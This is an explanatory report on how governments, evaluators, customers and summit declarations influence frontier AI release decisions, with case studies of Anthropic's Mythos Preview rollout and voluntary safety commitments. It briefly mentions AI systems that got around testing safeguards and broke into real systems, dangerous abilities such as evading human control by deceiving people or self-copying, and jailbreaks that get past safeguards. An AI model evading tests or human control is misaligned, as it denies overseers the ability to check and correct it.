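# How outside actors influence what AI developers release

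## How a release decision is made and how outside influence can be judged

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. In a release decision, such a company, or *developer*, chooses whether to offer a model or feature to other people, to whom, when, and with which safeguards (measures that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals or an automatic filter on requests). It can later delay, narrow or withdraw the offer. Most of the dispute concerns *frontier models*, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

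Governments, independent testers, academics, investors, customers, courts and employees all try to influence release decisions. An *external actor* is anyone who tries to do so without formal authority over the decision, including an engineer who works at the developer but has no say over the launch. A *route* is the chain of steps by which an external actor's wish reaches the people who decide, and it can fail at any step. For example, a security researcher might find a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) and tell a journalist, whose article alarms a large customer, who complains to the head of product.

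### From plan to withdrawal

Executives first plan how much computing power to use for a model, what it should be good at and roughly when to launch it. Outsiders can still change almost anything about this plan through law, finance, chip supply or promises the company has already made, but they seldom know it exists.

Research teams then train the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They use a huge body of data first, then examples and feedback that shape the model's behaviour. Outsiders influence this stage mostly through methods or datasets the developer has adopted, or people it has hired. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests, risks and safeguards published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes this stage in unusual detail. Early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities, so Anthropic held its first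 24-hour review of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely. Staff had an early version from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

Developers start testing a model's capabilities during training, by saving snapshots of it and testing several of them. Some tests run automatically. In others, experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge, or researchers measure how much better people do at a risky task with the model's help. Testers often use a version without safeguards to find the most dangerous things the model can do. Outside organisations can also test the model at this stage if the developer allows it. The nonprofit evaluator METR, the research group Epoch AI and several government organisations all tested Mythos Preview before its release. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues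 comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what the results mean for the company's risk assessment, though outsiders can still change the evidence that officer considers.

Engineers and policy staff meanwhile set the safeguards, and their choices depend on who will get the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automatic classifiers to monitor three kinds of request: prohibited ones, such as writing computer worms; risky ones with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and common security work, such as looking for flaws. It didn't block any of these requests, because only vetted partners had access. For models on general release, it planned to block all of the prohibited requests and most of the risky ones. An outsider who argues for a wider release is therefore also arguing for a stricter filter, perhaps without realizing it. Researchers can still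 influence what gets blocked at this stage by reporting jailbreaks or by pointing out legitimate work that the filter would stop.

The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model, though the public record rarely shows who made the decision. Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview decision, for example, gives reasons but doesn't name the people who decided. Outsiders who object at the last minute need either direct access to those people or the legal power to overrule them.

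Developers have several options between keeping a model in-house and offering it to everyone. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the model to selected users first and to the public later. The developer may also keep permanent tiers, with fewer restrictions for users who prove who they are and what they need. But what can happen after release depends more on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

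A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can filter or refuse any request, close an account, send the work to a weaker model or shut the model off. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer of two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the US government told it to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, the Commerce Secretary later allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Shutting off a hosted model prevents future use but does not remove exploits that people have already written with it.

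The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download. Each copy runs on its owner's machines, with no connection to the developer. The developer can delete the download page or publish a safer successor, but it cannot change or recall copies already downloaded, and their owners can retrain them to remove the refusals. An outsider who wants to stop an open-weight release therefore has to do so before the parameters are uploaded.

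Developers also change hosted models in less visible ways. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its programming tool. It lowered the default for how much the model reasons, introduced a bug that discarded the model's reasoning mid-session, and added an instruction limiting how much the model wrote between steps. Users complained for weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied users were largely to blame, then published a detailed admission after fixing all three problems. Customers had no part in making the changes but could still press for their reversal.

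### Sorting the routes

One way to group the routes of outside influence is by the means used: work done inside or for a developer, law and standards, persuasion, and money, including that of investors, suppliers, customers and insurers. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* is part of a taxonomy that covers only governments, and it focuses on what they achieve without legislation. For example, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, and the British government under Rishi Sunak obtained an agreement to test models before launch. The taxonomy also includes "jawboning", in which officials threaten regulation or withhold benefits until a company complies.

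A list organized by lever helps someone choosing whom to recruit or fund. A list ordered by lead time is more useful to someone who has just heard that a launch is three weeks away. The lead times below are rough.

| Latest useful start | Routes | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Years before release | Declarations between governments, new laws, company commitments, research units inside the developer | Negotiation, legislation, building a team whose results the developer trusts |
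| Months before | Seats on review bodies, access agreements for evaluators, conditions from investors or large customers | Appointments, contracts, security checks |
| Weeks before | Testing under an existing agreement, government requests to delay, persuasion by staff | Running the tests and getting the results read |
| Days before, or after release if the model is hosted | Orders under existing law, emergency court applications, press reports, customer complaints, jailbreak reports | Very little, if the groundwork exists |

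Fast ways to influence a release often depend on slower ones. A ministry can issue an order in an afternoon only if a legislature gave it the power years earlier, and an evaluator can warn of a problem in the final week before a release only if someone negotiated access months before.

### Four questions and five properties

External actors like to claim success, and developers like to look responsive, so neither side's account settles whether a route worked. Four questions do better:

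1. What did the developer decide before the outside act, and what did it decide after?
2. What shows that the act was the reason?
3. What would have happened anyway?
4. Did the change last?

Establishing what a developer originally planned requires dated evidence, so a leaked draft or a court exhibit is stronger evidence than an interview given afterwards. A documented request followed by a matching change is good evidence of outside influence. A meeting is weak evidence, since developers also brief officials about launches they do not intend to change. Judging whether the developer would have made the change anyway means looking for other reasons at the time, such as cost, a rival's launch or the developer's own test results, though the answer is never certain.

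A small case from June 2026 illustrates these questions. Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that sent some requests about building AI systems to a less capable model. AI researchers complained publicly, and within days Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the switch visible to users. It is clear what changed, the change addresses the complaint, and it seems unlikely that the company would have reversed itself so soon after launch without the complaint. But the restriction itself, which some of the researchers had criticized for slowing research, stayed in place. It is hard to tell whether the change would have lasted, because the shutdown of June 12 made the model unavailable to everyone before the end of the week.

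Routes also differ on five properties that help explain why one works where another fails. *Timing* is how early a route must start and how late it can still have an effect. *Information* is what the actor knows about the unreleased model. *Independence* is whether the actor can displease the developer without serious harm to itself. *Force* is what happens if the developer refuses. *Durability* is whether the effect lasts into the next model, or through a change of management or government.

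Outside actors with more information about a release tend to be less independent, because the developer grants their access. It is also easy to overestimate how long a developer's commitments will last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 version substantially rewrote the policy.

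### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Its stated reason for limiting access was the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, and a general release of models this strong would have to wait for better safeguards.

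Anthropic had chosen the main form of the restriction before the public knew the model existed. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft blog post that the company had left in an unsecured data store. The draft already set out a cautious rollout to a small group, meant to give defenders a head start. This suggests that the restriction should not be credited to the people who had urged AI companies to be cautious.

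The leaked drafts described plans to widen access gradually and to make the model more efficient "before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). By April 7, Anthropic had no plan for a general release of Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore became tighter after the drafts were written, and an outsider might have influenced that change.

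There is little evidence that outsiders influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict the model's release. Anthropic attributed the decision to its own testing, in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws without human help, and added in a footnote that its safety framework had not required the restriction. In external tests, the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, although it failed on a simulated industrial system. Anthropic included such findings in its risk assessment, but nothing published shows that they altered the release.

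A company official told Axios that the company had also briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards agency NIST about the model (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026). The Miami Herald reports that senior officials received briefings before the limited release. These accounts establish contact, but neither mentions a request to hold the model back. Officials may have made one privately, but without evidence of it, there is no basis for crediting them with the decision to limit the release.

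What would have happened anyway is disputed, because sceptics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public. The leaked drafts described the model as very expensive to run, and that spring the company had outages and capped usage at peak hours. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that safety alone had motivated the limit. A shortage would explain why there were few users, but it explains less well why the company picked maintainers of critical software and confined them to security work. Safety was therefore probably a major reason for those choices, even if capacity also mattered. The dispute hardly matters for judging outside influence, since both explanations are internal to the company.

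The strict form of the restriction lasted about two months. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general access to such capabilities. By June 11 the public was using Fable 5, which Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails. By October the original partners were moving into one of three access tiers for security professionals.

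On this evidence, the restriction came from Anthropic's own caution, and perhaps partly from cost. If outsiders were credited with it, campaigners would repeat tactics that had not worked, and governments might assume they had influence over developers that nobody had tested. A company that restrains itself voluntarily can also stop when it chooses, and a rival with the same test results may decide differently.

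This verdict may miss slow influence, which leaves few dated traces and is harder to detect with the four questions than quick influence. Years of argument by researchers may have shaped what Anthropic's staff consider reckless. There was also a precedent in OpenAI's GPT-2, which thezvi's *Claude Mythos* names as the only earlier language model that its developer at first kept from the public entirely. So although no outside act has been shown to have caused the April decision, one may have.

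A better candidate for outside influence came three weeks later, when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to the same model, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. Officials cited security, and some feared that the company would run short of computing power for the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the objection. The plan and the objection are both known, and about five weeks then passed before any expansion was announced. However, Anthropic was also investigating unauthorised access to the model at the time, which could have slowed it down regardless. On June 2, after what Anthropic described as weeks of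 work with partners and the US government, it expanded access to about 150 new organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first. The new total was about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The objection probably delayed the expansion and possibly made the conditions of entry stricter, but the group that eventually got access was far larger than the one the White House had opposed.

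## Declarations agreed between governments

A declaration is a statement that governments sign, usually at a summit. It places no legal duty on companies and rarely places any on the governments themselves. The EU, for example, treated the statement from the 2025 Paris summit as a non-binding instrument (Council of the EU, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

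A declaration can affect a release decision only through several later steps. If diplomats agree that outsiders should test powerful models before release, a government can cite that agreement when it founds a testing institute or drafts a law. The institute's officials then ask developers for early access, or a regulator demands it. If the testers find a problem, someone with power over the launch still has to take it seriously. This can take years, and the people who signed the declaration may have left office by then. Rishi Sunak and Kamala Harris, who represented Britain and the United States at the first AI summit in 2023, had both left office by early 2025.

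### What governments have signed

Five of the seven texts below come from a series of AI summits. Governments agreed on two of those five at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The G7 group of rich democracies wrote another of the seven, and leaders launched the latest at the United Nations.

| Text | Backers | What developers should do | Date | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 | Eleven actions, including outside testing | None | Since 2025, companies' own published answers |
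| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Ensure safety, for example through testing | Next summit in 2024 | None |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Test models and work with governments on testing | British tests ready for models due in 2024 | Tests by governments |
| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement, May 2024 | 10 and 27 countries, each with the EU | Accept a "particular responsibility" for safety | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Outside evaluations |
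| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries | Nothing specific | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Nothing specific | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Test before release and admit independent evaluators | None | Evaluators, and perhaps a UN institution |

None of these texts includes a penalty for a developer that refuses.

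At the Bletchley summit, the larger group of governments agreed on less than the smaller one. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), backed by both the United States and China, gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It mentioned testing as one way to meet that responsibility, but didn't specify what kind or how much. The next day, a smaller group without China met ten AI companies and accepted a role in seeing that outside evaluations take place "before and after those models are deployed", according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Sunak explained that companies shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework". OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also signed up to the agreement, which was non-binding, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment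 AI safety testing* (2023).

The G7 had published its Hiroshima code of conduct a few days earlier. It gives more detail than the other six texts on what developers should do, and covers finding and reducing risks before release, testing by outsiders, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do. For over a year there was no standard way to see whether companies followed it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a voluntary scheme in which companies answer a questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can compare these answers and perhaps later find that a company has not done what it said. But the answers describe a company's general practice, so they are of little help to someone worried about a particular release.

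At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments came closest to saying when a developer should hold a model back. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. Ministers listed abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, such as helping terrorists get chemical or biological weapons, or evading human control by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work out thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. If they had agreed on thresholds, a tester could have shown that a model had crossed an official one.

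The Paris statement contained no thresholds. It covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

Both countries returned for the New Delhi summit a year later and endorsed an even less demanding text. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "frontier" or "testing". The closest thing to a request to developers is a sentence recognising the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The other measures are mostly platforms, playbooks and guiding principles, and the participants usually "take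 note" of them. Some companies made their own promises at the summit, but the declaration doesn't depend on them.

### From a session at Bletchley to a network of institutes

The founding of state testing institutes is the usual evidence that declarations work. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the American and British institutes among the major tangible outcomes of Bletchley. The chair's statement from the testing session also records the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI). The institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

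The session itself probably didn't lead to the two institutes, because both were announced before it. Sunak had announced the British institute a week earlier, and it grew out of a taskforce his government had set up months before that. Harris announced the American institute on November 1, the day before the leaders discussed testing. The summit as a whole may well have prompted both announcements, since Britain, as host, would have wanted something to show for the event, and the United States wouldn't have wanted to arrive with nothing.

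The Bletchley session is more likely to have prompted the institutes founded later. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed that November. All three governments had taken part in the session, where participants said they planned to invest in public testing. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the session was the reason. These governments could also have been copying Britain, or reacting to the same advances in AI that had worried Sunak.

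The next step is much better documented. In Seoul, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent that acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Press coverage made this sound a little firmer. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), for example, reported an agreement to launch the network. The network's members first met in San Francisco six months after the summit.

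The later steps are harder to connect to any release decision. For the network's first joint test, the institutes used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released in July 2024. The choice was sensible for comparing methods because everyone could get the model, but nobody could have recalled it whatever the test found. Membership in the network doesn't give an institute access to unreleased models. Institutes have to get that access from each developer or from the government of the country where the developer is based.

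In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. British officials played down the effect. The wording the United States agreed to at Bletchley is loose enough to allow the request. Under it, governments were to oversee evaluations of models developed "within their countries" and to work with other governments "as appropriate".

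The papers document how a statement at one summit led to a network at the next. The claim that the Bletchley session caused governments to found institutes is only an inference, and there is no public evidence that the network has changed a release.

### Are declarations worth the effort?

The best argument for declarations is that the summits where they are agreed create deadlines. Ministers and executives who might otherwise put off a decision have to make it before they appear in public. Before the Bletchley summit, British officials pressed the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, as a minister later told the UK Parliament. This worked even though the declaration was not yet in force. Much of a summit's influence may therefore come in the weeks before it, so those who want to use one have reason to start then.

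Summits can also start work that continues after they end. In the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the work. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers resolved to support more such reports. A shared account of the evidence makes it harder for a government to claim that the risks were unknown, although it won't stop a launch.

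A weaker benefit of these declarations is a common vocabulary. The phrase "frontier AI" and the idea of testing before deployment appear in texts from both 2023 and 2026. Officials in different countries can use them to compare tests or draft laws without starting from scratch. But researchers and companies were already using such language, so diplomats probably did more to spread it than to invent it.

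Declarations also bring in countries that have no frontier developers of their own, such as Kenya and Rwanda, which were at Bletchley. People in these countries use the same models and face many of the same risks, but developers rarely consult their governments about a release. Signing a declaration gives these governments some claim to be heard, but little power unless they also get testers and access, which is why the 2026 Call for Control asked for both to reach every region.

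The main argument against declarations is that consensus weakens them. A text that needs the agreement of 87 governments can include only what the least willing will accept. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports criticism that the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public, and Fortune (2026) found that the week brought strong investment but few binding commitments. Smaller groups don't necessarily produce binding commitments either, since the G7's code was detailed but just as voluntary. But no text has combined very broad support with a precise demand on developers.

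Agendas also change between summits because each host picks the theme. The first gathering was an AI Safety Summit, Paris hosted an AI Action Summit and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit. There may be good reasons for the change, as many governments care more about jobs and access to AI than about the risks of models they don't make. But it means nobody follows up on unfinished work. The Seoul thresholds are the clearest case. Ministers of 27 countries set themselves a task with a deadline, and the next summit's statement didn't include the outcome. When a task with a deadline is dropped from the next statement like this, declarations have probably failed as a way to influence developers.

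AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. His argument is persuasive about speed but less so as a reason to skip declarations, because they take up little of a regulator's time. The danger is that a government will sign one and think it has done enough.

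### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 governments returned to the stricter language of 2023 and 2024, and a few went further. Capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and executives were warning publicly about the pace of development. On September 21, the day before leaders began speaking at the UN General Assembly, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International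 Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The Call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Its first demand, mandatory testing, is addressed to companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory in any useful sense, and none of the signatories promised to do so. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, so the countries that are home to most leading developers had not agreed to it.

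On September 22, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek agreement in 2027, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Staying off the Finnish and Norwegian list may have been part of that role, though Burnham didn't say so. Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* reports that his office also said Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, which would matter a great deal to a release decision if Britain could get it. AP's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* observed that Burnham would first have to persuade other countries and then the companies, which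 would be even harder.

Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. The American developers were closer to Burnham's position than to Trump's. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

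Trump's rejection makes a G20 text with real demands unlikely, because the United States is a member and the group works by consensus. Cooperation on narrower matters is still possible. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham's visit also brought a British-American partnership on AI defence. American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping that week. Such talks could matter more than any broad declaration, because the two governments together have authority over most frontier developers.

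The UN's own work is at an earlier stage. The General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Call. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the secretary-general, welcomed both and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel can supply evidence for a later agreement, but it has no power over developers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called the situation urgent and welcomed the leaders' appeals, but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre, 2026, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

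### What to write into the next text

A drafter who wants to influence releases could start with something like this:

> By June 30 each year, starting in 2027, each signatory will publish a list of the frontier models offered in its territory. For each model, it will state who tested the model before release, for how long and with what access. If a developer refused to allow a test, the signatory will say so and will not buy the model for government use until a test has taken place.

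This clause makes governments responsible, since only they can sign a declaration and then order their own officials to carry it out. It sets a deadline before the end of Britain's G20 presidency, so journalists and campaigners can see whether a government has missed it. The list also covers how long the testers had and what they could see, which makes it harder for a developer to offer a token test in the last two days before launch.

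The consequence is modest because a declaration can't impose fines. But governments control what they buy, and a developer would lose some revenue if twenty of them stopped buying from it. Some signatories will worry about cutting themselves off from the best models. If they refuse the purchasing rule, the drafter should drop that rule rather than the published list, since naming developers that refused a test also puts pressure on them.

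The clause covers models offered in a country, wherever the developer is based, so Kenya or Norway can take part and the text isn't useless if the United States stays out. For open-weight models, the drafter should add that testing has to finish before the developer uploads the parameters. The signatories could ask the network of institutes to decide each year which models count as frontier models, because a technical definition fixed in 2027 would soon be out of date.

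Weakening this clause to win more signatures would be a mistake. Bletchley is a better model, with a broad declaration for everyone and a narrower statement for those willing to do more. The narrower statement can stay open for others to join, as the Call for Control does, and those who sign early can turn it into national law without waiting for the rest. Ritchie makes a similar case for Britain in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that the voluntary principles companies accepted in Seoul could supply most of the content of a law requiring tests before release.

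The drafter should also address the problem AISI ran into in September. A government may have good security reasons to look at a model before foreign testers do, but without a time limit its review can last until after the launch. The text could limit the review to a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, after which the developer may share the model with the other signatories' institutes. The United States would probably not agree to this now, but a later administration might.

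Finally, the declaration should make a report on earlier promises the first item at the next summit and name an official to present it. If ministers in Seoul had done this, the French hosts would have had to explain in Paris what had happened to the promised thresholds.

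## Safety commitments companies make to governments and at summits

Safety commitments are public promises that companies make, mostly at a government's request, about how they will develop or release their models. They rarely have legal force, but they can affect a release decision more directly than a declaration does because the company making the promise also releases the model. But that company usually decides what the promise means and whether it has kept it.

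### How governments obtain a commitment

Officials usually start with a draft text and a date on which a president or minister will announce it, then settle the wording with the companies in private. The companies gain some goodwill and perhaps a say in later regulation. The government gets in weeks something that a legislature might take years to pass. The first big set of commitments, which the White House obtained in 2023, was openly a stopgap. The companies intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

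Commitments that many companies will sign tend to be loosely worded. Those made at the 2024 Seoul summit, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), use the phrase "as appropriate" four times. One of these uses lets each company decide whether to consult its home government when setting its risk limits.

The government then publishes the text with a list of the companies that agreed to it, and others can join later. Apple joined the White House commitments a year after the first seven companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined the Seoul list by February 2025. Each company carries out the commitments in its own way, often by publishing a policy. Neither text assigned anyone to check the results, so academics and nonprofits later did so, working mostly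 from what the companies chose to publish.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. All sixteen promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking (a practice known as *red-teaming*);
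2. share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and one another;
3. protect the parameters of unreleased models from thieves, including thieves on the staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to tell when a model produced a sound or an image;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them;
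7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model. The red-teaming commitment comes closest, but a company that found something alarming could still release the model without breaking its word. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market, so it didn't cover a model that only matched the leading ones. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

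The Seoul commitments went further. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, which the UK government called a world first. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework was supposed to work roughly like this:

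1. The company sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards.
2. It tests each frontier model before release, and sometimes before and during training, to see how close the model is to a threshold.
3. It chooses safeguards and judges how much risk would remain with them in place.
4. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

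The last step is probably the strongest promise about releases that so many developers have made together. But each company controls every step before it, so a developer that sets a high threshold or judges its own safeguards generously will never have to stop. The text also lets companies' approaches "evolve" on all eight of its numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy. A company that changes its approach has to explain its reasons publicly.

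The Seoul commitments gave outsiders some useful material. Under them, people must be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies must also share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they can't publish, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks.

### New Delhi and the White House accord

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers made two narrower pledges, to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve model testing in more languages and cultural settings. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili might reveal a problem before a launch, but neither pledge requires a company to act on it.

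The White House returned to voluntary commitments that autumn after failing to agree on something stronger. Officials had drafted an order to create a regulator run jointly with industry, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Both men then signed the voluntary accord that Donald Trump presented on September 29, along with leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Their readiness to sign suggests that they didn't expect the accord to constrain them much. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed commitments in both 2023 and 2024, were not among the six companies.

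Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor also assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Companies were already taking or had promised some of these steps, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out.

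The accord also had no deadlines for two months, until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on some. By December 31, each company was to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Minimum internal standards were due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

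The accord is easier to check than the Seoul commitments but requires less. Whether Meta has hired an auditor by January 1, for example, is a yes-or-no question. However, the accord sets no threshold above which a company must withhold a model. A company could receive a damning audit, promise to fix the problems eventually and launch the model the following week without clearly violating the accord.

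OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before the accord was signed. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes the cancellation as a reason for the White House meeting, so the decision helped produce the accord rather than resulting from it.

### Three attempts to score the promises

Researchers have scored these commitments in different ways. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised the White House. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) assessed the safety policies that followed the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded companies' safety practices more broadly, including their commitments.

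| Scoring | Material | Method | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | What 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13%; average 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8%; median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and answers to a survey | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | Anthropic 2.66 (C+), Mistral 0.33 (F), on a scale up to 4.3 |

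Wang and colleagues split the White House text into specific criteria, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it met the criterion. This makes the scores hard to dispute, but they reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. On protecting model parameters, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Wang and colleagues point out that others mostly don't develop models, so the promise hardly suited them. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off.

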